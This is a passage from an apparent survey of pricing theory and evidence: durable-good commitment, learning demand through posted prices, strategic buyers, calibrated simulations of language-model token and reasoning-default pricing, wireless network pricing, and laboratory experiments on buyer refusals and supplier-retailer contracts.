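A provider that leases the good instead of selling it still owns every unit, so a price cut would lower its income from all of them. The same lecture notes give an example by Jeremy Bulow in which a good lasts two periods and users' values for each period's use are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With no costs or discounting, a provider that leases charges 0.50 in each period and earns 0.50 per user over both. If it sells without a promise about later prices, it sells to 40% of users at 0.90 and then to another 30% at 0.30, and earns 0.45 per user. Leasing solves the provider's commitment problem but leaves users worse off, and welfare is 0.75 instead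 of 0.775, out of a possible 1.

A refund promise does the same. Suppose the provider in the running example promises to refund the difference if it ever lowers the price. After selling 6 units at 5, a cut to 3.50 would earn 4.50 on new sales and cost 9 in refunds. A cut of any size d earns 2d(3 − d) and costs 6d, so it loses 2d². Users can therefore trust the price of 5, and welfare returns to 31. The notes point out that such guarantees are hard to enforce if the seller can cut prices secretly or offer a better model at the same price.

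Two recent papers find that a seller can escape the Coase conjecture without any promise about prices. In *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture* (Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes, 2023), the seller writes a contract that can cover several periods, and in each period decides whether to keep or replace it. The buyer's value is either high or low, and the seller's payoff stays above the low value by a fixed margin, however patient both sides are.

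Whitmeyer (2026), in *More Goods Means More Commitment*, considers a seller with many goods and one buyer, who values each good at a high or a low amount independently of the others. Suppose the amounts are 3 and 1 and equally likely. In a one-shot game, the seller would charge 3 for each good, earning 1.50 per good on average and leaving half the goods unsold. Whitmeyer proves that if the number of goods grows fast enough relative to the players' patience, the seller earns nearly 2 per good, the buyer's average value, even though it can't commit. The seller can accurately predict the buyer's total value for a large collection, so it can price the whole collection slightly below that total and expect the buyer to accept. If patience grows much faster than the number of goods, the seller earns only 1 per good and the buyer keeps the other 1. Total surplus approaches 2 per good in both cases,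 compared with 1.50 in the one-shot game.

The conjecture does poorly for e-books, which should suit it because they last forever, cost almost nothing to copy and are hard to resell. Alex Tabarrok and Tim Groseclose studied this market, and Tabarrok reports in *A Beautiful Theory Falls to Ugly Data* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) that prices start well above marginal cost and don't fall steadily, and that sales continue over many periods. Tabarrok thinks publishers manage to commit. Groseclose favours a model by Simon Board and Marek Pycia in which a reader who doesn't buy the book turns to another one, or to the library, and never comes back. Users who leave for good aren't waiting for a price cut, so the provider has less reason to make one.

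### Learning demand one sale at a time

If the provider can keep its price but doesn't know the demand curve, its regret is the profit it loses, over all its sales, compared with charging the best fixed price from the start. *The Power of Two Choices in Dynamic Pricing* (2026) interprets regret as the most a firm would pay to know the demand curve in advance, for example through market research.

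In the standard model, T users arrive one after another, and each wants one unit. Their values lie between 0 and 1 and are drawn at random from the same unknown distribution. The provider sees only whether each user buys. Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton analysed this problem in a 2003 paper that started the study of learning from posted prices, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award*. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) summarises their proof that no method can guarantee a regret that grows more slowly than √T. For 10,000 users, that is about the revenue from 100 sales at the highest possible price.

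A provider may learn nothing about demand by charging the best price. Suppose the provider in the running example sells every week and knows only that average weekly demand is either 16 − 2p or 21 − 3p. The best price is 5 for the first curve and 4.50 for the second, but both curves give 6 units at a price of 5. A provider that always charges 5 will never find out which curve is true, and if it is the second, it earns 0.75 a week less than it could. *Dynamic Incentive-aware Learning* (2020) calls a price at which all the possible demand curves meet an uninformative price.

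A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the slopes of the two curves differ by a small amount d. If the provider charges e more or less than the uninformative price, average sales under the two curves differ by d·e. Detecting that difference through random variation takes about 1/(d·e)² sales, and each costs about e² in profit, so telling the curves apart costs about 1/d², whatever e is. Not telling them apart costs about d² per sale, or d²·T in total. If d² is 1/√T, both costs are about √T, and the provider can't avoid a loss of about that size.

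A provider can come close to this limit by treating each price as an arm of a multi-armed bandit, trying K evenly spaced prices and gradually dropping those that earn less. The best of these prices earns only about 1/K² less per sale than the true optimum, because profit is nearly flat around its peak. Eliminating the other prices loses about K²·log T in total. The two losses balance when K is about (T/log T)^(1/4), which is six prices for 10,000 users, and regret is then about √(T·log T). Kleinberg and Leighton's method achieves this rate.

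The calculation relies on a single, smoothly rounded peak. Without such conditions, regret can grow like T^(2/3), or about 460 for 10,000 users, because a sharp peak may lie between two tested prices. If all users have the same unknown value, regret grows only like log(log T). The provider can raise the price in small steps until someone refuses, then go back and raise it in much smaller steps. Four such rounds are enough for 10,000 users.

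Learning affects welfare less than it affects profit. If the provider in the running example tests prices of 4 and 6 equally often, its average profit falls from 18 to 16. Average consumer surplus rises from 13 to 14, and average welfare falls from 31 to 30, because the high price lowers welfare more than the low price raises it. A provider that starts below its best price can raise welfare while it learns. Once the provider has learned its best price, welfare is the same as in the one-shot equilibrium.

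A seller can learn faster by offering several options, because a user's choice among them reveals more than a yes or no to a single price. The November 2026 paper on the power of two choices studies menus of two options, such as two subscription levels. Its subtitle calls them "as good as full feedback", meaning that the firm learns as if it could see each customer's value. *Dynamic Pricing Without Knowing the Demand Function* (Besbes and Zeevi, 2008) treats a harder version, in which the seller has a fixed stock and a deadline, and so less time to test prices.

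### Learning from the quantities users buy

When a user buys many units, the provider observes how many they buy, not only whether they buy. *Watch and Learn* (Roth, Ullman and Wu, 2015) uses these quantities to find the best prices for many goods at once when the buyer's benefit function is unknown.

They start from the fact that profit can be concave as a function of quantity even when it isn't concave as a function of price. In their example, the buyer's benefit from x units is √x and each unit costs the seller 1. At a price p, the buyer takes 1/(4p²) units, and profit is 1/(4p) − 1/(4p²), which isn't concave. To sell x units, the seller has to charge 1/(2√x) per unit, so profit as a function of quantity is √x/2 − x. This is concave and peaks at 1/16 of a unit, where the price is 2.

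The seller can't choose the quantity directly, so the method has two loops. The inner loop picks a target quantity of each good and adjusts the prices until the buyer takes those quantities. It uses Low and Lapsley's rule for networks, with the target in place of capacity. The outer loop records the profit at each target and moves towards targets that earn more.

Roth and colleagues prove that the number of price changes needed grows at most polynomially with the number of goods and the required accuracy. By contrast, the previous section's price grid for 10 products would need 10³⁰ tests. Their guarantee requires the buyer's benefit to be strongly concave, so that small price changes can't cause large jumps in quantity, and the seller's profit to be concave in the quantities bought. It still holds if the buyer's chosen bundle is only approximately the best one, or if quantities vary randomly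 around the best bundle.

The second condition can fail when one price serves different users. In the earlier example, where prices of 4.83 and 6 are equally good, marginal revenue jumps up at the quantity where user 2 starts to buy, so profit isn't concave in total quantity and the search may stop at the wrong peak. When the conditions hold, the method finds the one-shot equilibrium, so welfare is the same. Roth and colleagues also apply the method to a road authority that sets tolls to minimise total delay without knowing how congestion affects each road, and there it leads to the joint optimum.

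### Buyers who hold out for a lower price

These methods assume that users respond honestly to each price. That is reasonable if every sale is to someone new, but a returning buyer can influence future prices. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, give the example of online advertising, where one advertiser may be the only bidder for thousands of slots a day. If the advertiser refuses every price above a few cents, an ordinary learning algorithm will estimate that the slots are worth only that much and set the price accordingly. The algorithm's regret is close to zero by the usual definition, because given those refusals no fixed price would have earned more.

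Amin and colleagues therefore define strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a buyer who answered honestly. Whether this regret can be small depends on the buyer's patience, which they measure by T_γ, the sum of the buyer's discount factors over all rounds. T_γ is about 10 if the discount factor is 0.9 per round and about 100 if it is 0.99.

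Their simplest algorithm starts at a price of 1, the highest possible value, and multiplies the price by a number β just below 1 after each refusal. Once the buyer accepts, the price stays the same for good. A buyer with a value of v gives up v − p by refusing a price p for one round, and in return pays (1 − β)·p less in every later round. If the discounted sum of those later rounds is S, it is worth holding out until the price has fallen to

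v/(1 + (1 − β)·S).

For 10,000 rounds, Amin and colleagues set β to about 0.99. A buyer with a value of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 (so S is 9) then accepts at about 0.92. With a discount factor of 0.99, S is 99, and the buyer refuses for about 70 rounds and then pays about 0.50 in each remaining round, so the seller loses about half the revenue it would get from an honest buyer. Their bound on regret grows like T_γ·√T, so the loss is a small share of revenue only if T_γ is much smaller than √T, which is 100 here.

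If values vary from round to round, the seller can separate testing from selling. In Amin and colleagues' second algorithm, the seller offers each price from a list for a number of test rounds, charges the one that earned the most for the rest of the phase, then starts a longer phase. The buyer gains nothing by lying after the tests, because those rounds don't affect later prices. A buyer who lies during the tests misses out on good deals, so longer tests make lying less attractive.

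Every pricing algorithm has regret of at least T_γ/12 for some buyer, where T_γ is the buyer's effective horizon. The proof turns any pricing algorithm for many rounds into a method for selling once to a buyer with an unknown value. Any such method loses at least a tenth of the highest possible price for some buyer, and the repeated game loses nearly that much for each round of the effective horizon. If the buyer doesn't discount, T_γ = T, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds and the seller can't profit from anything it learns. *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (Zuo, 2026) describes as well known the related result that a seller who can commit and is exactly as patient as the buyer does best by charging the one-shot price every time.

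Menus help here too. In Zuo's mechanism, the seller tracks a range that contains the buyer's value and offers two options. If the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the buyer can have 80% of the service for 0.32 or all of it for 0.42. A buyer prefers the full service only if its value is above 0.5, so its choice halves the range. The seller repeats each menu for enough rounds that a buyer who misleads the seller loses more than it gains from lower prices later. Zuo proves that regret then grows only in proportion to T_γ, which matches the lower bound. For a given discount factor, regret stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are, which is impossible with single prices.

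Holding out tends to raise welfare when the buyer's value stays the same, because the lower price brings in buyers whom the one-shot price would exclude. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and no costs, the one-shot price of 0.5 excludes half of buyers and gives an efficiency ratio of 0.75. Under the falling price with β = 0.99, even a patient buyer with a value of 0.1 starts buying after about 300 of the 10,000 rounds, and the refusals waste a few per cent of the possible welfare.

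### Adjusting the price by its slope

A provider can also adjust its price in small steps, each in the direction that seems to raise profit. The result depends on whether it accounts for how users respond. If the provider in the running example treats current sales as fixed, it keeps raising the price until nobody buys, and welfare falls from 31 to zero. The outcome is the same when the provider and users move at the same time.

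A provider that anticipates how demand responds to its price adjusts that price using the full slope of its profit, D(p) + (p − c)·D′(p). In the running example, this slope is 4(5 − p) while both users buy. If each price change is a tenth of the slope, the distance to the equilibrium price of 5 shrinks by 40% at every step.

*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) gives general conditions for this to work. After each change, users must be at least at a local best response, and that response must vary smoothly with the leader's choice. The leader may observe the slope of its payoff with random errors. The process then settles at a local Stackelberg solution, where no small change in the leader's choice would increase its payoff. If users also adjust gradually, they need to do so faster than the provider, or it will react to sales that don't yet reflect its last price.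 The method doesn't apply to a single user who buys all or nothing, because that user's response isn't smooth. The provider also has to know or estimate the slope of demand, and estimating it brings back the cost of testing prices.

A local solution may not be the equilibrium. When user 2's a is 5, a provider that starts at a price of 4 stops at 4.75, where profit has its lower peak, just as a search in small steps does. Welfare is then 28.9, compared with 24 at the equilibrium price of 6, because user 1 buys more and user 2 still buys a little.

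## Simulations of calibrated pricing models

Simulation studies model a market instead of testing prices on real users. They measure some of the model's parameters, such as how a service's accuracy improves with computing time, and assume the others, usually including how much users value the service. They then solve for the equilibrium by backward induction. Some compare it with a centralised solution, which isn't always the joint optimum.

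### A provider that sets a price and a default

Gundogan and colleagues model a language-model service whose provider announces a price p per token and a default number of reasoning tokens. The user keeps the default, picks another number or leaves. With r reasoning tokens, the model answers correctly with probability

Q(r) = D + A·(1 − e^(−br)),

where D is its accuracy without reasoning, A is the most that reasoning can add and b is how quickly the gain runs out. The user pays for T(r) = T₀ + r tokens, where T₀ covers the question and the final answer, and waits t(r) = t₀ + c·r seconds. The payoffs are

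user: v·Q(r) − p·T(r) − θ·t(r)

provider: (p − ρ)·T(r) + α·Q(r) − β·t(r).

A correct answer is worth v to the user and α to the provider, which expects accuracy to bring users back. Each second costs the user θ in waiting and the provider β in occupied machines, and each token costs the provider ρ. A user who keeps the default also gains δ in convenience. If the user leaves, both get zero.

A user who sets the amount buys (1/b)·ln(vAb/(p + θc)) tokens, the earlier formula with the delay cost written out as θc. This user's payoff is concave in r, so a small move from the best amount lowers it only slightly. The user keeps any default that is worse than their own choice by no more than δ, as long as it also beats leaving. These defaults form an interval whose endpoints have a closed form in terms of the Lambert W function, the inverse of x·eˣ. If δ is zero, the interval contains only the user's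 own choice, so the default can't change how much reasoning the user gets.

At a given price, the provider's best default depends on its margin on one more reasoning token, γ = p − ρ − βc.

- If γ is zero or positive, every extra token pays, and the provider picks the longest default the user will keep.
- If γ is −αAb or lower, every extra token loses money even after counting the gain in accuracy, and the provider picks the shortest.
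- In between, the provider has a favourite length, (1/b)·ln(αAb/(−γ)), and picks that or the nearest length the user will keep.

Only the price is then left to choose, and Gundogan and colleagues search for the price that earns the most.

### Fitting the accuracy curve

Their two open models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, each have 8 billion parameters. To fit the curve, they cut off the reasoning at a series of fixed lengths and sampled three answers to each question at each length. The fits for Qwen3-8B differ widely across the five sets of questions.

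| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Most that reasoning adds | Tokens for half of that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 28% | 68 points | 260 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 35% | 23 points | 2,640 |
| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 4% | 30 points | 3,670 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 74 points | 6,130 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 60 points | 7,490 |

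The model matters as much as the questions. On AIME 2025, reasoning adds at most 31 points for the DeepSeek model.

The measured delays are less convincing. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B takes 0.0009 seconds per token, or about 1,100 tokens per second. That is much faster than one user would normally see from such a model on a single graphics card, so the figure probably averages over many requests that ran at the same time. If a lone user waited ten times as long, the delay would reduce their utility by 0.045 per token at the assumed θ. The first reasoning token adds only 0.021, so this user would buy no reasoning at any price.

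### How close the default comes to the joint optimum

For AIME 2025 and Qwen3-8B, Gundogan and colleagues assume v = 250, θ = 5, δ = 5, ρ = 0.005, α = 80 and β = 5, in arbitrary units of money. The equilibrium price is about 0.0125 per token. This gives the provider a margin γ of 0.003, so it picks the longest default the user will keep.

They do not compute the joint optimum, but their payoffs determine it. Payments cancel, which leaves welfare of

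(v + α)·Q(r) − ρ·T(r) − (θ + β)·t(r).

A planner adds tokens until the next one is worth no more than it costs both sides, which gives

r = (1/b)·ln[(v + α)Ab / (ρ + (θ + β)c)] = (1/0.000113)·ln(0.02748/0.01403) ≈ 5,950 tokens.

The table compares this with three other outcomes. The user's payoff under the default includes the convenience benefit of 5, which welfare leaves out.

| | No default on offer | User's own choice at 0.0125 | Provider's default | Joint optimum |
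|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.0101 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | – |
| Reasoning tokens | 3,110 | 1,790 | 4,170 | 5,950 |
| Accuracy | 22% | 13% | 28% | 36% |
| Provider's payoff | 19.0 | 16.0 | 34.5 | – |
| User's payoff | 7.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | – |
| Welfare | 26.1 | 17.1 | 30.6 | 33.3 |
| Efficiency ratio | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 1 |

At a price of 0.0125, a user who chooses how many tokens to buy buys too few for two reasons. The user ignores the 80 that the provider gains from a correct answer, and pays 0.0125 for a token that costs the provider only 0.0095, including machine time. The provider gains from every extra token, so it sets the longest default the user will accept. This moves usage towards the joint optimum, which is longer still. If the convenience benefit were above about 14 instead of 5, the longest default the user would accept at this price would exceed the optimum.

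The default adds less welfare than the jump from 17.1 to 30.6 suggests, because a provider that couldn't set a default would charge less. Its best price would be 0.0101, at which the user would buy 3,110 tokens and welfare would be 26.1. The default therefore adds 4.5 to welfare and lowers the user's payoff from 7.1 to 1.1.

Even this gain depends on two assumed benefits. If users keep defaults out of inertia and get no real convenience, the user's true payoff under the default is −3.9, worse than leaving. The provider's benefit of 80 per correct answer is also doubtful, because some of it may come from customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival. Without that benefit, the joint optimum falls to about 3,490 tokens, which the default exceeds. The efficiency ratio is then 0.96 with the default and 0.99 without it, so the default lowers welfare.

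The same formulas give a very different market for GPQA Diamond. Qwen3-8B gets 35% of these questions right without reasoning, so a user will pay up to about 0.41 per token for the 213 tokens of question and answer. The provider charges that price and sets a default of about 12 reasoning tokens, where a planner would choose about 435. The provider takes nearly all the gains, but the efficiency ratio is still above 0.99 because reasoning adds little net value on these questions.

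### When the provider chooses how much to compute

*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis et al., 2026) studies competing providers that charge for every token and choose how much computation each answer gets. In its opening example, one provider can reach 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25 or 90% at $1, and its only rival can reach 50% at $0.50 or 95% at $10. Both charge 25% above cost, and users value each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02.

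The better provider's cheap mode is worth $1.40 and costs $0.25, so it creates welfare of $1.15. Its expensive mode creates $0.80. Users prefer the better provider in either mode, so it picks the expensive one, where its profit is $0.25 instead of about $0.06. The efficiency ratio is 0.70. The rival's best offer limits the better provider's computation, much as the convenience benefit limits the default's in the other model. In both models, a provider with a positive margin on each token adds computation until it reaches the user's limit, which may or may not exceed the optimum.

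Artola Velasco and colleagues then measured accuracy and token use for nine Llama and Qwen models without built-in reasoning and three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They took prices of around $0.10 per million tokens from a public list, assumed a 25% margin for every provider, and valued a percentage point of accuracy on GSM8K at $0.008. Providers without reasoning models could generate up to 64 answers to each question and return the best one. The simulated providers took turns changing their computation until none could gain from another change.

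In the market without reasoning models, the price of anarchy was 1.19, so the equilibrium lost 16% of welfare. In the market with reasoning models, where one model offered users more than its rivals at every level of computation, the loss was about 0.6%.

As a remedy, the paper proposes an auction in which each provider bids a quality and a price for a task. The provider offering the highest value, defined as quality minus price, wins. The user pays the winner's quality minus the second-highest value. The winner's payment therefore rises one for one with its quality, so the provider adds computation only while the gain in quality exceeds the cost, as a planner would.

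| Per query, in thousandths of a dollar | Market, no reasoning models | Auction | Market, reasoning models | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's value | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| Providers' profit | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Welfare | 5.8 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 7.4 |

The auction raises welfare by 25% in the market without reasoning models, more than one would expect from the price of anarchy alone. It also sends every task to the best provider, while some users in the market choose worse ones by mistake.

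The split of the gain between the user and the winning provider depends on the runner-up. In the two-provider example, the rival can offer a value of only $0.50, so the user would pay $0.90 and keep $0.50. The user keeps slightly more in the market, $0.55, although the auction raises welfare from $0.80 to $1.15. The auction also needs a reliable measure of quality, and Artola Velasco and colleagues warn that bidders might collude.

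### Pricing one service among many

Both of these studies assume a value for a correct answer. *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game* (Guo, Bai and Jin, 2025) instead infers users' preferences from traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many language models. The data cover the 20 most-used models and 20 applications between April and July 2025.

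Guo and colleagues treat each application as one user with a fixed number of tokens to buy, which it splits among services to minimise its total cost. The cost per token of a service is its price, plus weighted terms for delay and congestion, minus a perceived value that represents the model's quality and brand. The applications' choices affect each other through congestion, but they have a single equilibrium by Rosen's theorem. Guo and colleagues assume that the observed traffic is this equilibrium and adjust the weights and perceived values until the predicted traffic fits the data. In a market of 13 services for coding, the fit had an R² of 0.898.

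The method finds one provider's best price while holding all rivals' prices fixed. It uses a neural network to merge the less important rivals into a single representative one, which makes the problem much smaller. In four simulated markets, the resulting price earned between 95.1% and 98.5% of the highest possible profit and took one to five seconds to compute. In a separate test with eight services, an exhaustive search took about ten minutes.

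These percentages compare two solutions of the same model, so they measure the algorithm's accuracy, not how well the price would work on OpenRouter. The model can't produce the welfare loss in the running example, because each application buys the same total at any price, and a higher price only moves tokens between services. The model leaves out the provider's costs, so "profit" here means revenue. The study doesn't compute a planner's solution.

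The treatment of congestion is odd too. Guo and colleagues define congestion as traffic divided by capacity, and estimate capacity as traffic divided by speed. At the observed traffic, a service's congestion therefore equals its speed in tokens per second, so faster services look more congested. The perceived values can compensate for this error when the model is fitted, but the error could distort the predicted response to a new price.

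### Centralised solutions in wireless and edge networks

Comparisons of Stackelberg outcomes with centralised ones go back further in wireless network engineering. Wang, Lau and colleagues report an equilibrium "very close" to the social optimum in *A Distributed Market Framework for Mobile Data Offloading*. In their model, the buyers lead. Each stream of mobile data offers a payment to nearby WiFi access points, which then decide how much of it to carry and share the payment in proportion to what they carried. The benefit from each access point is logarithmic, w·ln(1 + x) for x units.

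With R identical access points and plenty of capacity, their formulas imply that the access points receive R/(R − 1) times their cost per unit, which is twice the cost with two access points and 11% above cost with ten. In one of their examples, two streams have weights w of 1 and 2 and cost 0.1 and 0.3 per unit to carry. Two access points would each carry 4 units of the first stream and 2.33 of the second, while a planner would have them carry 9 and 5.67. The efficiency ratio, based on the streams' benefit minus the access points' costs, is 0.83.

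A capacity limit closes most of this gap. If each access point can carry only 7 units in total, the equilibrium uses 6.33 of them and the ratio is 0.94. If the limit is 1 unit, the equilibrium and the planner both use all of it and differ only in how they split it between the streams, and the ratio is 0.97. Scarce capacity had the same effect in Başar and Srikant's network model, where logarithmic benefits also led the provider to fill the link.

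*Joint User Association and Resource Pricing for Metaverse* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) compares competing sellers of bandwidth for virtual-reality services with a centralised scheme. It simulates ten users and three sellers, with most of the users' parameters drawn at random and each user's demand falling linearly with price. The competing sellers have unlimited capacity, while the centralised scheme has a fixed amount. The centralised scheme earns more once that amount is large enough, but it maximises the sellers' weighted revenue rather than welfare, so it is closer to a cartel than to a planner. With ample capacity and no costs, a planner would make bandwidth free, and competition brings the price closer to that than a cartel does.

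*Technology Choices and Pricing Policies in Public and Private Wireless Networks* models a benevolent provider, which is closer to a planner, but it counts only users' net benefit as welfare, so payments to the provider count as a loss. By this measure, the running example's ratio would be 13/40, or 0.33, instead of 0.775. The simulated users send email or watch video, and their benefit is a constant minus a term that shrinks as their connection gets faster. The paper mainly compares two ways of sharing a radio channel. One can guarantee each user a speed, so the provider can charge for it, while the other allows only a subscription charge.

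Zhang and Zhang (2013), in *Competition Between Wireless Service Providers*, compare a single owner with two competing owners instead of with a planner. Two access points share the same radio frequencies, so traffic on one slows the other. With linear demand and equal interference in both directions, they prove that welfare under a single owner is at least 3/4 of welfare under two competing owners, and can be many times higher. When interference is almost as strong as an access point's own congestion, the ratio of single-owner to competitive welfare is close to (1 + 1.5s)/(2s), where s is how fast users' willingness to pay falls with total traffic. If s is large, congestion hardly matters, competition drives the price towards zero, and the ratio approaches the familiar 3/4 for linear demand. If s is 1, the ratio is 1.25, because the competing owners set prices so low that the network fills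 up.

### How much depends on the assumed values

A small change in the assumed value of a correct answer to the user can change the conclusions of the main example. In the table, only this value changes, and every measured parameter for AIME 2025 and Qwen3-8B stays the same.

| Value of a correct answer | Equilibrium price | Provider's default | Joint optimum | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
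| 200 | 0.0096 | 4,120 | 4,500 | 0.99 |
| 250 | 0.0125 | 4,170 | 5,950 | 0.92 |
| 300 | 0.0146 | 4,620 | 7,200 | 0.89 |

Which row applies depends on what users would pay for a correct answer, and measuring the accuracy curve more precisely would not show that. Nobody in the study was asked what they would pay or had to pay.

The simulations also make assumptions about users' behaviour. In the model of Gundogan and colleagues, the user calculates the best number of tokens exactly and keeps a default only if it is no more than 5 worse than that choice. Artola Velasco and colleagues allow for mistakes but choose how often users make them. Guo and colleagues use traffic data from real choices, and the good fit supports their account of which applications use which services. The fit is weaker evidence of what those applications would do at a price that no service has charged.

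## Laboratory experiments with sellers and buyers

The simulations above had to assume what a correct answer is worth to a user, but in a laboratory the experimenter sets the value. A participant playing a buyer receives a value for each unit and earns in cash the difference between that value and the price. The participant playing the seller receives a cost for each unit and earns the difference between the price and that cost. Because the experimenter fixes these values and costs, any departure from the predicted equilibrium comes from how people behave.

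The usual format is the posted-offer market, in which the seller announces a price and the buyers can only accept or refuse. Many experimenters interested in sellers have replaced the buyers with a program that buys every profitable unit, although human buyers often refuse some of these units.

### Buyers who refuse profitable units

Engle-Warnick and Ruffle (2006), in *Buyer Concentration as a Source of Countervailing Power*, put one seller in a market with either two or four human buyers for 30 rounds. Everyone saw everyone's costs and values. The seller's marginal cost rose with output. Prices here are in points relative to the price at which buyers would buy the jointly optimal quantity. In each round, a buyer could buy up to four units, worth 35, 20, 20 and 5 points.

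The seller's best price in theory is 20. At that price, a buyer gains 15 points on the first unit and nothing on the next two, so the prediction relies on buyers accepting those two units anyway. A buyer who refuses them loses nothing and lowers the seller's profit from 550 points to 400 in the two-buyer market, or from 640 to 540 in the four-buyer market.

| Per round | Two buyers, predicted | Two buyers, observed | Four buyers, predicted | Four buyers, observed |
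|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 20 | −7 | 20 | 12 |
| Seller's profit | 550 | 321 | 640 | 414 |
| Each buyer's profit | 15 | 84 | 15 | 48 |
| Efficiency ratio | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The observed prices are medians, and the other observed figures are averages over seven two-buyer markets and eight four-buyer markets. Results varied a lot between markets. In three of the four-buyer markets, the median price was 16 to 19, close to the prediction. In three of the two-buyer markets, it was more than 20 points below the efficient level.

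In the basic model, a lower price raises welfare. Here prices were lower than predicted, but welfare was also lower because each buyer refused about 0.8 profitable units per round. At a price of zero with no refusals, the seller would have earned 480 and the efficiency ratio would have been 1.

Buyers refused equally often in the two treatments, so refusals alone don't explain why two buyers got lower prices than four. Engle-Warnick and Ruffle suspected that sellers who knew they faced only two buyers were more afraid of losing one. They ran 15 more markets in which the seller knew only that there was "a small number of buyers, but more than one". In these markets, two-buyer and four-buyer prices were almost the same for the first 14 rounds, which supports their explanation. From round 15, however, two-buyer prices fell below four-buyer prices again, although the sellers still didn't know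 the number of buyers. The buyers' behaviour probably mattered as well.

Refusals in these markets were rare at first, became common, and then faded after about round 20. This pattern fits buyers who refused in order to get lower prices later, since refusing gained them less as fewer rounds remained. It also fits buyers who were annoyed by high prices and calmed down as prices fell. Sellers responded only slightly to refusals, lowering the next round's price by about 0.4 points for each extra lost sale.

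An earlier experiment found a much larger effect of the number of buyers. *Some factors affecting demand withholding in posted-offer markets* (Ruffle, 2000) studied markets with two sellers, so it does not test monopoly pricing. Engle-Warnick and Ruffle report that in one pair of its treatments, two buyers refused seven times as many units as four buyers did, and prices were significantly lower with two buyers. Each of the two buyers had twice as many units to buy, and a refusal by one left the two sellers competing for the other. Ruffle also found more refusals when buyers received a smaller share of the gains from trade.

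A single session that Vernon Smith ran in 1981, with one seller and five human buyers, is at the other extreme. Nobody refused a profitable unit in 11 rounds, and the price reached the monopoly level by the fifth. Engle-Warnick and Ruffle point out that each of Smith's buyers wanted only one unit, so refusing it meant giving up the whole gain. The buyers also didn't know how much the seller was earning. It is unclear how much this mattered, because in Ruffle's markets telling participants more about the unequal split did not increase refusals and mildly helped sellers collude.

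One measure of a seller's success places its profit on a scale from 0, the profit at the efficient price, to 1, the monopoly profit. Sellers in six earlier single-seller posted-offer experiments scored between 0.44 and 1. By the final round of Engle-Warnick and Ruffle's experiment, sellers scored about 0 against four buyers and −1.9 against two. Engle-Warnick and Ruffle warn against reading their experiment as a test of monopoly power, because buyers lost little by refusing to buy and the predicted split was extremely unequal. The experiment is better evidence on how the number of buyers matters.

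In *Do buyer-size discounts depend on the curvature of the surplus function*, Normann, Ruffle and Snyder (2007) had one seller deal with buyers of different sizes. Large buyers got a discount only when the seller's marginal cost was rising. Suppose each unit is worth 10 to a buyer, the seller's last unit costs 8 and the one before it costs 4, and buyer and seller split the gain evenly. A buyer of only the last unit splits a gain of 2 and pays 9. A buyer of both units splits a gain of 8 and pays 16, or 8 per unit. With a constant marginal cost, both buyers would pay the same price per unit.

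### Wholesale prices and the split of joint profit

Refusal is a natural tactic for a retailer, who buys repeatedly from the same supplier and can order less without giving a reason. In *Experimental Investigation of Supplier-Retailer Contracts*, Keser and Paleologo (2004) tested the wholesale game in which a retailer orders stock before knowing demand. Fifteen pairs of participants at New York University played 30 rounds, always with the same partner. Each unit cost the supplier 50 and sold to customers for 250, and demand was equally likely to be any number from 40 to 230.

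| Per round | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale price | 176 | 151 |
| Units ordered | 96 | 90 |
| Supplier's profit | 12,126 | 7,845 |
| Retailer's profit | 5,011 | 6,786 |
| Share of maximum joint profit | 74% | 63% |

The supplier's share of joint profit was 54% instead of the predicted 71%. The most common price was 150, halfway between the supplier's cost and the retail price, which splits the profit equally if every unit sells.

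A lower wholesale price should have raised joint profit. If retailers had ordered the best quantity at a price of 150, 116 units, the pair would have earned 84% of the maximum on average. But retailers ordered too little, averaging 98 units in the rounds when they ordered anything. They ordered nothing in 36 of the 450 rounds, and two participants accounted for 29 of those. Leaving out the rounds with no order raises the observed share from 63% to 69%, which Keser and Paleologo report as statistically indistinguishable from 74%. With only 15 pairs, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

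Suppliers may have charged less than predicted because they wanted to be fair, feared small orders or couldn't work out the best price. Katok and Wu (2009), in *Contracting in Supply Chains*, removed the first two motives by pairing each of their 200 participants with a computer. Some played suppliers against a program that always placed the order that was best for the retailer. Others played retailers and received terms the experimenters had fixed. Each unit cost 3 to make and sold for 12.

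Against the program, human suppliers found the best wholesale price. The median price equaled the theoretical optimum both when demand ranged from 0 to 100 (7.50) and when it ranged from 50 to 150 (10.50). At 7.50, the supplier gets two-thirds of the joint profit. Katok and Wu conclude that the low prices in Keser and Paleologo's experiment were probably due to social concerns. However, Katok and Wu's suppliers could also try out any price on screen and see the order it would bring before committing to it. Some of Keser and Paleologo's suppliers may have set low prices because they lacked that help.

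Katok and Wu also tested buyback and revenue-sharing contracts, which shift some of the risk of unsold stock to the supplier and should lead the retailer to order the quantity that maximises joint profit. The table gives the average orders in the first 100 rounds when demand ranged from 0 to 100, and the share of maximum joint profit that an order of that size would earn on average.

| Contract | Theory | Human retailer, computer supplier | Computer retailer, human supplier |
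|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale price only | 37.5 (75%) | 42 (81%) | 37 (75%) |
| Buyback | 75 (100%) | 56 (93%) | 57 (94%) |
| Revenue sharing | 75 (100%) | 64 (98%) | 50 (89%) |

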